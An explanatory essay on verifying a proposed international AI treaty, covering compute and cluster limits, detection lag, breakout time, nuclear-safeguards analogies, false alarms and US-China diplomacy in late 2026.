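# Verifying an International AI Treaty: Detection Lags, Lead Times and What Monitoring Could Reveal

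## What an AI treaty would limit and what verifying it means

Proposals for an international AI treaty would have states limit some part of AI development, usually the largest training runs or the chips used for them. Their supporters fear systems that escape human control, help terrorists build weapons or give one country a decisive military advantage. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. A state that signed one would give up something valuable, and would be foolish to do so if its rivals could continue in secret. The proposals therefore include verification, which means gathering and assessing evidence on whether each party follows the rules. Timing matters as much as accuracy. If a party's cheating achieves its aim after six months but takes a year to detect, the treaty has failed even though inspectors eventually found the violation.

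### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets the parameters by running data through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers start with pre-training on a broad mass of text and other data, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks and ways of behaving. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and doesn't change the parameters.

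Training and inference both consist of huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations. One such operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or a three followed by 24 zeros. Developers use AI chips, which perform many operations at once, and connect thousands of them in a data centre. Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. "Compute" means this computing power, whether counted in chips or in operations.

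AI improves through more compute and better algorithms, but only compute leaves much of a physical trace. People can share an idea for a better algorithm in conversation. Code and the parameters of a finished model fit on a storage drive, and anyone who holds them can copy them. The chips that provide compute are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them at a time. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's supply. The chips also need a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

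For these reasons, the most detailed treaty text now available, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), limits compute. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction unless development stops first. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a stand-in.

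Compute is a rough stand-in for an AI system's abilities. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed cap on compute allows more capable systems over time. The same chips can also be used for both training and inference, so even a complete list of a country's chips would not show how they are being used.

### The limits on offer

MIRI's draft puts its central limit on the size of training runs. The table gives the thresholds.

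| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; start only with inspectors' written approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

A developer planning a run in the middle band would provide all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and could order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

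Two of the details close loopholes. Developers can reduce the work of training by using less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which has the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot recall those models, but they could stop people from training them much further.

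The cap is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, would have exceeded it threefold. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms and for their own uncertainty about where danger begins. They describe all their figures as guesses open to revision. Arms control has used numerical limits before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

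A second type of rule limits how many chips may be housed together outside international monitoring. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster must be in a declared facility, meaning one that its owner has reported to the other parties. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed the limit. States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

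The cluster limit makes small unmonitored clusters too slow to train a forbidden model. Sixteen H100s at top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week, but would need about two years without interruption to reach 10^24, or about four at the half speed that the draft assumes in its cost estimates. Linking many small clusters over a network could get around this limit, but the draft forbids that too, along with rotating chips between sites to avoid the count. That prohibition is much harder to check than the size of a building full of servers.

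Research bans target the other source of progress. MIRI's draft would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would undermine the treaty's own verification, while allowing narrow applications. Its most concrete rule is that training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist approved by the technical body. An unfamiliar method in a monitored run would then be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. To detect research that never reaches a monitored run, the draft relies on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is not equivalent to counting chips, because a researcher can think about algorithms anywhere.

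Limits on measured capability would regulate what a model can do, regardless of what went into making it. In one version, before a company widely releases a frontier model, evaluators measure how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the company delays the release if the risk looks unmanageable. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a newer version, in which AI companies would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

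Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores mean better prediction.

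Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A treaty between states would face a further difficulty, because inspectors can refuse a training run based on its planned FLOP but can measure perplexity only once there is a model to test. A party that hid the model would therefore also prevent them from measuring its perplexity.

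### Four things to check

Whatever the rule, inspectors have much the same job of finding out which models, data and code were used on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that job into four checks. Most of the researchers work at RAND, an American policy research institute, and they drew on existing literature and 18 interviews with experts.

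In a hypothetical case, a state declares one data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its report for the month lists inference on an existing model and one training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that the inspectors had approved.

- **Are the declared uses accurate?** Inspectors need to know that the run in the report really produced the model in the report. The operators might have used other code or other data, or twice the FLOP they wrote down.
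- **Do the declared uses follow the rules?** Here inspectors take the record as true and compare it with the treaty. They confirm that the run stayed under the cap, that its methods were on the whitelist, and that any required safety tests gave the results the state reported.
- **Do the declared sites have unreported uses?** The work in the report has to add up to the work the chips actually did, which inspectors might estimate from power meters and other sensors. In this example 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours at top speed, or in a little over two days at half speed. A gap of a few days in the month's accounts would leave room for a forbidden run.
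- **Do undeclared sites exist?** The state may have a second data centre that it never mentioned, or a large number of chips scattered over many small locations.

The other three checks mean little without the fourth, because a state could follow the rules at its declared data centre and do its forbidden training elsewhere. Equipment attached to chips cannot solve this problem. As Scher and colleagues point out, inspectors must know where the chips are before they can verify their use. MIRI's draft therefore requires tracking down chips that owners already have, as well as following new ones out of the factory. Relying on owners to come forward would not reassure anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

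Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of gathering the evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that states could eventually become confident in a combination of these methods. For now, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods, many of which nobody has yet built or tested under attack. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal those insiders are.

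This framework and MIRI's rules also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Three months on 5,000 H100s at half speed comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some twenty times MIRI's ceiling, so a treaty with MIRI's thresholds would have to catch much smaller violations. A looser treaty would be easier to verify but would permit more dangerous models, and negotiators would have to choose between the two without an agreed estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous. Baker and colleagues do not analyze that choice, but they note that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that the number was low enough.

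Verification in this sense means detecting hidden violations. If a government openly abandons the treaty, the other parties don't need verification to know it, and their remaining options are sanctions or stronger measures. Refusing entry to inspectors falls between hiding a violation and openly abandoning the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest handling refusals as in nuclear non-proliferation, where other states may presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide.

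### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that any such treaty would need, have begun to talk about AI risks without accepting limits on training or chips. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the talks have so far avoided chips, which most treaty designs would count.

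During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House uses the term "super intelligence" for the same arrangements. In a speech in November, Bessent described exchanges on how each side tests advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) records no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Such a channel could build trust and working contacts,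 but it depends on governments choosing to report their own incidents, whereas verification has to work even when a government doesn't want to disclose what it is doing.

Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The closest the two came to a limit was on military use. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions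 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That restricts how armed forces use AI, but not training or chips. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

People outside the two governments are pressing for something firmer. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to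 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his rules would apply to companies under a government's own authority, which are far easier to inspect than those in a rival's territory. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

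## Detection lag: how long a violation stays unnoticed

Detection lag is the time from the start of a violation until another party has evidence strong enough to act on. Usually only the violator sees the first forbidden act, so the other parties can measure the lag only in hindsight. The lag has three stages. First, someone notices a signal, such as a warehouse that draws several megawatts more than its stated business would need. Analysts then confirm that a violation caused the signal by ruling out a cryptocurrency mine, a permitted data centre or a clerical error. Finally, they attribute the violation to a party to the treaty. The hidden chips might belong to a government, a company that has deceived its government, or a foreign customer renting through a shell company.

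Suppose a state switches on a hidden cluster on 1 January. An analyst flags the site in satellite images on 1 May, an informant confirms on 1 August that the staff are training a forbidden model, and on 1 September investigators trace the chip purchases to a ministry. The lag is eight months: four to the first signal, three more to confirmation and one more to attribution.

The lag would divide differently in other cases. A defector from the project could supply all three parts in one interview. An inventory that comes up 5,000 chips short may be a quick first signal, but it doesn't show where the chips went or how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which they expect to be hard to find. With chip tracking, the first signal would often be a gap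 in the count, and confirmation would probably take up more of the lag.

### Early enough to matter

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for warning signs that are both early and reliable in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A sign is early if the other parties learn of a violation before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable if they are very likely to learn of it at all. Inspectors measure reliability as detection probability, the chance of catching a given violation within a stated period, which can be high even when the lag is long.

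Random checks on chips show how. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civil nuclear material to make sure that states aren't turning it into weapons. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, it gives a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the total number of items, D is the number a cheater would have to tamper with, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI. It assumes that the world has 2.5 billion usable AI chips, a deliberately high figure, and that a violation needs 10,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching it. If the violation needed 100,000 chips, about 58,000 checks would be enough.

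If inspectors spread those checks evenly over the year, they would have about a 17.5% chance of detecting a violation each month and would find half of all violations within 3.6 months. If they did all the checks in December instead, the detection probability for the year would still be 90%, but a violation that began in January would run for eleven months before anyone could find it. Both figures assume that inspectors know where the chips are and recognise misuse when they see it.

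Response time begins when detection lag ends. It is the time from usable evidence until the other parties have stopped the violation or cancelled its gain. Breakout time is how long the violation takes to yield the advantage that the treaty was meant to prevent. Monitoring can prevent that advantage only if

detection lag + response time < breakout time.

If a hidden project would give a state an advantage after 12 months and other governments need three months to stop it, they need evidence within nine months. A discovery in the eleventh month can still bring penalties, and a state that expects penalties may decide not to cheat. But if the advantage is decisive, the cheater may by then be strong enough to ignore them. The detection lag also varies from case to case, so negotiators can only ask how often the evidence would arrive in time.

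### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has worked with this kind of deadline for decades. Its standard inspection agreement calls for "timely detection" if a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful uses, but doesn't define "timely detection" or "significant quantities". According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers in 1977 and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines. The numbers later appeared in the *Safeguards Glossary*.

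The agency starts with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Next comes conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume a well-prepared cheater, who has already built the necessary plants, tested the process with substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA holds that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and sets these goals:

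| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals can be longer for a state where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times and defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step toward a weapon. Either way, the inspectors' timetable is based on how long a cheater would need.

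The one-month goal in the first row of the table does not meet the agency's own standard, because a month is at least three times as long as the conversion takes. Cochran, a physicist who had long worked on nuclear weapons issues for an American environmental group, thought the estimate of 7–10 days was realistic. In 1945 the laboratory at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thought a month was far too short for diplomacy to stop a state that already had the metal. In 7–10 days, the agency's staff could not even report to its governing board and have the board report to the UN Security Council. Inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

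For weapon-ready metal, detection lag plus response time exceeds breakout time, and inspecting a little more often wouldn't change that. With low-enriched uranium, inspectors have months because the cheater has most of the work left to do. The same reasoning favours AI rules that forbid an early step. Under MIRI's draft, a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility is already a violation, so the other parties can act while the cheater is still installing chips. A treaty that restricted only training runs would give them only the length of the run to detect the violation and respond.

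The goals in the table concern abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. In a protracted diversion, the state takes a little at a time, and inspectors look for the loss by balancing the material accounts over a longer period. That is hard at a plant that handles plutonium in bulk. Cochran put the normal discrepancy in the accounts of a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel at 0.5% to 1% of what passes through it. At a large commercial plant, a state could divert a significant quantity in about a month and hide the loss within that discrepancy.

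Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because they come in whole units with serial numbers, but computing time, like the plutonium, is hard to account for exactly. If operators can account for only 98% of the chip-hours at a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the missing 2% is equivalent to 200 chips running all year. At half their peak speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft.

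An AI treaty would also lack a firm equivalent of the significant quantity. Even for nuclear weapons, where the physics doesn't change, Cochran's organisation argued that the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so inspectors who based their schedule on it would have to inspect more and more often.

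### Combining several channels

Governments would watch for violations through several channels at once. To see how these add up, take three with invented monthly chances of detecting a hidden project: 5% for satellite images, 5% for electricity records and 10% for insiders who talk. For now, treat any detection as sufficient to act on. If the channels are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all three miss in a given month is

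0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81.

So the chance of detection is about 19% a month, and the chance of detection within t months is 1 − 0.81^t. Half of such projects are detected within 3.3 months, the median lag, and 90% within 11 months. About 8% are still undetected after a year. Insiders alone, at 10% a month, would give a median lag of 6.6 months and take 22 months to expose 90%.

If the breakout time is 12 months and the response time is three, governments have to find the project within nine months to meet the timeliness condition. On these numbers, they do so in 85% of cases. If the breakout time is only six months, they have three months to find it, and the same monitoring succeeds in 46% of cases.

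Real detection channels are unlikely to be independent. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods can cover one another's weaknesses, but some of the evasion techniques they list could defeat several methods at once. A state could put a data centre inside a power plant to mask the centre's electricity use, and the plant's heat could also hide the chips from infrared satellites. A small, closely guarded staff working underground would leave fewer people who might talk and less to photograph.

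The table shows what happens to the lag under three simple kinds of correlation, again with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Median lag | Time to detect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| The two weaker channels catch only what insiders also report | 6.6 months | 22 months |
| Half the projects face a 32.5% monthly chance, half only 5% | 4.2 months | 31 months |
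| 30% of projects are invisible to all three channels | 6.0 months | Never |

In the third row, the average monthly chance of discovery starts at about 19%, the same as in the first row. The median lag hardly changes, but the time to reach a 90% chance of discovery nearly triples. Careless projects are discovered quickly, so after a year almost every project still hidden is a careful one, with a 5% chance of discovery each month. The median mostly reflects the careless projects, but the greatest threat to a treaty is a state with a capable security service, which is likely to be careful.

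Adding more detection channels therefore helps only if they fail for different reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects. If a dozen of the 28 depended on detecting a violator's electricity use, a state that could hide that use would evade all twelve.

The chance of detection would also change over time. A growing project needs more staff and power, which should make it easier to find, but its managers may also learn to hide it better. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a similar problem for nuclear weapons. In the model, technologies that help a state build weapons in secret improve continuously, while detection improves in occasional jumps when governments pay for new equipment. Between jumps, the chance of detection falls and the lag grows.

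### False alarms

More monitoring also produces more false alarms. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so on-site inspections mattered for verifying a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

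How much an alarm means depends on how common cheating is in the first place. Suppose that 5% of the parties under observation are cheating, that monitoring raises an alarm for 80% of cheaters, and that it also raises one for 10% of honest parties. Among 1,000 such cases, 50 are cheating and 40 of those set off an alarm. Of the 950 honest ones, 95 set off an alarm as well. The chance that an alarm points to a real violation is

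40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

So about seven in ten alarms would be false, even though the monitoring catches four out of five cheaters. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 10 of the 865 cases without one (about 1.2%) involve cheating.

The 5% figure is invented, and nobody knows the right one for an AI treaty. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* assumes a 5% yearly chance of a covert attempt to build nuclear weapons. It cites four clandestine programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, a count that excludes any that went undetected.

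Inspectors can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal before they raise an alarm. The IAEA usually caps the false-alarm probability in its accounting checks at 5%. If the example used that cap and the same 80% sensitivity, an alarm would mean a 46% chance of cheating. But a stricter test normally misses more cheaters, and those it misses stay hidden until the next check.

Frequent checks through many channels produce more false alarms. Suppose each of three independent channels has a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given month. Over a year, which amounts to 36 checks, a compliant state would have a 52% chance of setting off at least one. A treaty with dozens of parties would produce false alarms regularly, and investigators would need enough staff to clear them quickly, because a backlog would delay the investigation of real violations.

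### From suspicion to proof

In the example, an alarm is eight times as likely from a cheater as from an honest party. If a second check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises from 30% to 77%, and a third alarm raises it to 96%. These figures assume that the checks are independent. If the first alarm came from a cryptocurrency mine that looks like an AI data centre in infrared images, another infrared image would lead to the same mistake. An interview with a former employee or a look at the building's customs records might correct it.

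Waiting for a second source can take much longer than waiting for the first. With the three independent channels above, which have a 5%, 5% and 10% chance of detecting a hidden project each month, half of all hidden projects are detected by at least one channel within 3.3 months. If governments require detections from two channels, the median lag rises to 10.5 months, and detecting 90% of projects takes more than two years. If breakout takes 12 months and a response takes three, requiring the second detection cuts the share of projects caught in time from 85% to 42%.

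In practice the second detection should come sooner than this, because analysts know where to look after a first signal. They can point satellites at one building instead of searching a country, and interview the people who worked on it. The speed of follow-up may therefore affect the lag as much as the sensitivity of the original monitoring does.

Nuclear inspectors have separate terms for the stages between suspicion and proof. To the IAEA, a discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors see. Many discrepancies have innocent causes. If one involves at least a significant quantity of nuclear material, the agency treats it as a possible anomaly, a condition that might result from diversion or that prevents inspectors from ruling diversion out. It treats broken seals and refused inspections the same way. A broken seal doesn't show that material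 is missing, so the agency measures the material to find out.

Proving a violation would often be harder for AI inspectors than for nuclear inspectors. Nuclear inspectors can establish that plutonium is missing from a store without knowing what its owner intends to do with it, but the same AI chips can run permitted inference one day and forbidden training the next. Finding an unexplained data centre would therefore not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model there, and the operators could stop the work and erase the records before inspectors arrived. If the treaty also forbids undeclared clusters, inspectors only have to show that the chips are there.

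The suspected state controls much of the evidence and gains from delay. It can dispute the images, offer a plausible explanation or argue over the terms of a visit. An intercepted message or an agent inside the project may convince an accusing government, but it may be unable to reveal this evidence without losing the source. It could still act alone, but would find it harder to persuade an international body or a sceptical ally.

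An estimate of detection lag means little unless it states what counts as detection. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow the race to superintelligence. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimated how much compute China could divert before the agreement without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". American intelligence might well suspect a diversion before it had such evidence, so the estimate doesn't show how long China could avoid suspicion.

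Governments can require less proof for some steps than for others. In the agreement Daley sketches, a joint technical body would request access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation, and the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. Satellite images of the hidden cluster that an analyst flagged on 1 May might be enough to justify demanding a visit, even if penalties had to wait until investigators found the link to the ministry in September.

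## Breakout time: how soon a violation could pay off

Breakout time depends above all on which chips the violator can use. In a covert breakout, a state hides chips from the other parties and trains a forbidden model on them. It works in secret, but only with as many chips as it has managed to hide. In an open breakout, a state withdraws from the treaty, or simply sends the inspectors home, and turns its declared data centres over to forbidden work. The other parties know almost at once, but the state has its whole stock of chips from the first day. With no detection lag to speak of, the condition for stopping it in time becomes

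response time < breakout time.

A state could also combine the two by deceiving the monitoring equipment at a declared data centre, so that forbidden training looks like permitted work. It would then have a large stock of chips and some period of secrecy.

A rule that slows secret breakout can speed up open breakout, or the reverse. Much of the disagreement over treaty design is between people who worry more about hidden projects and people who worry more about the deal collapsing in the open.

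### How long the training run takes

The length of a training run is

T = C / (N × u),

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips and u the useful FLOP that each chip performs per second. In a large run, chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A useful rate of 4 × 10^14, about 40% of an H100's peak, is a reasonable working figure. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips would then take

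10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

The table gives times for other runs and other stocks of chips. Its outer columns match the low and high ends of MIRI's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape even a serious effort to find them.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the cap in MIRI's draft) | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
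| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 290 days | 58 days |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 hidden chips, which would have cost about $300 million in 2025, a violator could repeat that training in about nine days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 30 times as much compute.

These times are short compared with plausible detection lags. The three hypothetical monitoring channels from the discussion of detection lag together have a 19% chance of exposing a hidden project each month. At that rate, they would expose about 86% of projects during a 290-day run, 18% during a 29-day run and 4% during a six-day run. These figures understate the chance of detecting big clusters, since 500,000 H100s can draw 350 megawatts before cooling and would be much easier to notice than 10,000. Still,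 a government that started looking only when the final run began would usually be too late to stop a run on a large cluster.

### What comes before and after the run

Developing a model takes more compute than the final run alone. Researchers may have dozens of ideas for improving a model, and they usually test them by training many small models. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so the researchers have to test them again with more compute. They also need compute to generate and filter data, and some runs go wrong. Suppose all this takes three times as much compute as the final run. The total for a model with a 10^26 FLOP final run is then 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take more than three years on 10,000 chips, nearly four months on 100,000 and 23 days on 500,000.

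More chips won't speed up everything, because somebody still has to acquire them, fit out a building and recruit skilled people who can keep quiet. A hidden project with 100,000 chips might spend twelve months gathering and installing them, six months on experiments, one month on the final training run and two months putting the model to use. Breakout time starts at the first step the treaty forbids, so it could be most of those 21 months under a treaty that bans undeclared clusters, as MIRI's draft does, but three months under one that bans only large training runs.

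A cheater could save time by starting from a finished model. MIRI's draft limits the further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would exceed in about seven hours. One reader commenting publicly on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out the Plan A scenario, worried that newly published techniques could make already downloadable models far more dangerous. If so, a cheater could skip the large, expensive first stage of training.

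It is harder to say when breakout ends, because a finished model does not by itself give a state a strategic advantage. Another participant in that discussion argued that a hidden project would still have to build robots, weapons and more data centres, and that other states would see this and attack. The value of a hidden model also depends on what everyone else has. One of the forecasters behind Plan A thought that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage in a world full of legal AI, but might give it a real one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The reply was that a cheater would have more to seize in a world full of AI, because it could build a smarter model in secret, move it onto a few percent of the existing data centres and put it in charge of existing robots.

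### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the efficiency gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. At that pace, a run that takes T₀ today would take

T₀ / 6^t

after t years. The 290-day run on 10,000 chips would shrink to 48 days after one year and to 8 days after two. Put another way, the required time would halve every four and a half months or so.

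A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive at the same rate. After about two years and seven months, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would ever permit, could produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, the treaty's technical body would have to divide the cap by six each year. By the end of that period the cap would be 10^22 FLOP, and the draft doesn't require runs below that level to be reported.

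Progress of this kind also gives a patient cheater a reason to wait. On 10,000 chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost eight years with today's methods. If the project's managers left the chips switched off for 18 months and then used the methods of that time, they could complete an equivalent run in about six and a half months, finishing roughly two years from now. Switched-off chips draw no power and give off no heat, so they would also be harder to find during the wait.

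All of this assumes that the sixfold pace continues under a treaty and that the improvements reach the cheater. Ho and colleagues measured progress while companies were spending freely on research and had more and more chips for experiments. A treaty that restricted both would presumably slow that progress.

### How fast a hidden project would move

Despite these short training times, the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to move slowly. In its Plan A scenario, a deal made in 2029 delays superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, most further progress comes from adding compute under supervision, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Anyone who cheats has to compete with an industry that has vastly more chips.

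In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.5% as much compute as everyone else uses for that research. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

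Being slower than the rest of the world is a different matter from being slow, though, and breakout time depends on the second. The scenario stops the race about a year short of superintelligence, and one reader asked why a covert project should then need more than ten years to do one year's work. The forecasters' answer is compute. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of them wrote that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The group also estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI progress about five times faster once AI systems do the research. That amounts to

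speed ∝ compute^0.7.

If the rule also holds for reductions in compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would be about 11 times slower, so a year's work would take about 11 years. Nobody has tested the rule on a project like this, but it explains the long estimate. With an exponent of 0.5, the same work would take about five and a half years.

According to the same comment, such a project would also find it hard to stay hidden for long, and it could not easily use the best legal AI systems for its research, because their operators would be monitoring their use. The forecasters' best guess is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040. They put the chance that the deal itself collapses or badly degrades by then at about 50%.

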